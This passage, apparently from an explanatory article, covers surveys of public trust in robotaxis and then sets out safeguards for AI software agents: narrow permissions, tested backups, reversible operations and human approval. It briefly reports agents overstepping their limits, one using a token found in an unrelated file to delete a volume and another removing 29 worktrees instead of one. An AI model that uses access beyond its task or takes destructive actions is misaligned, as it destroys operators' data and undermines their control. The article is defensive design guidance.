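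More recent surveys suggest that opinion depends on whether people ride in the cars. The Assembly's paper cites one from the University of California, Berkeley, in which 72.5% of riders trusted the cars' safety, compared with 51% of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco and 47% of other drivers. Part of the gap is probably self-selection, since people who distrust robotaxis are less likely to ride in them.

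The same paper cites a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter vehicle rules. The poll found that 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The poll doesn't show how an incident affects trust, because that would require asking the same people before and after it.

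Riders' behavior is some evidence of trust. Waymo's rides in California reached a record in the quarter that began with the Fourth of July jam, so most customers either forgave the company or never heard about the problem. A company that measured trust by bookings would conclude that the jam had done no harm, even if it had angered the city's bus passengers.

### Safeguards for software agents

The same options apply to an agent that has deleted the wrong files. Its operator can shut it down, limit its access, switch to a better model, change the computer system so that mistakes do less damage, or accept the risk. While nobody knows what went wrong, the right first step is to shut the agent down by revoking its passwords and tokens. After that, four safeguards deal with different parts of the problem.

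| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Actions outside the task, such as deleting live data during a test | Misuse of a permission the task needs |
| Tested backups | Permanent loss of data | Downtime, loss of the newest data, leaks and unwanted emails |
| Reversible operations | Permanent loss from a mistake that somebody notices in time | Mistakes that nobody notices before the delay ends |
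| Human approval | Mistakes a person can recognize beforehand | Mistakes that look harmless, or that a tired person waves through |

An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, even if the person who assigned the task has more. An agent that checks why a website is slow needs to read its logs, but usually doesn't need to delete anything. The operator can give it a password that only allows reading and expires when the task ends. The operator should also move other passwords out of the agent's reach, because PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file.

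A backup limits a loss to whatever has changed since the backup was made. If a company backs up its bookings every hour and an agent deletes them all 50 minutes after the last backup, the company loses 50 minutes of bookings. But the company can only rely on its backups if it has tried restoring one to a spare computer and checked that the records are there. The backups should also be in a separate account with a different password, so that the agent can't delete them.

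Undoing a reversible operation is faster than doing a full restoration. For example, a system can move deleted files to a trash folder and wait before erasing them. The delay only helps if it lasts until someone notices the deletion. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks at it until 9 a.m. on Monday, Railway's 48-hour delay will have ended on Sunday evening.

### When people approve everything

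Requiring human approval lets a person stop any action, including one that nobody could undo, but how well this works depends on how often the agent asks. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, and one in 2,000 would do serious damage. Checking each request for 15 seconds would take 50 minutes a day, and the user would see a harmful one only about once every ten working days. After nearly 2,000 harmless requests, many users would approve the next without reading it. If they read only one request in ten, they would miss about 90% of the harmful ones.

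Suppose the agent asks for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, and there are five of these a day. The user can check them all in 75 seconds. This works only if the system, not the agent, determines which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that misclassifies a deletion as harmless won't ask for approval.

Even a careful user can approve a harmful action if the request describes it wrongly. If PocketOS's agent had asked to delete a volume used only for testing, a developer might well have agreed. A better request would come from the hosting company's system and list what the volume contains, how recently customers used it and whether a separate backup exists. Gaubert's agent could similarly have triggered a warning that it was about to remove 29 worktrees when its task was to remove one.

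Narrow permissions and tested backups don't depend on anyone paying attention at the right moment, so operators should reserve human approval for actions such as emails and payments, where those safeguards help least. For example, an operator could let an agent answer one client at a time without approval, but require approval for any message to more than ten people and show the number of recipients in large type.
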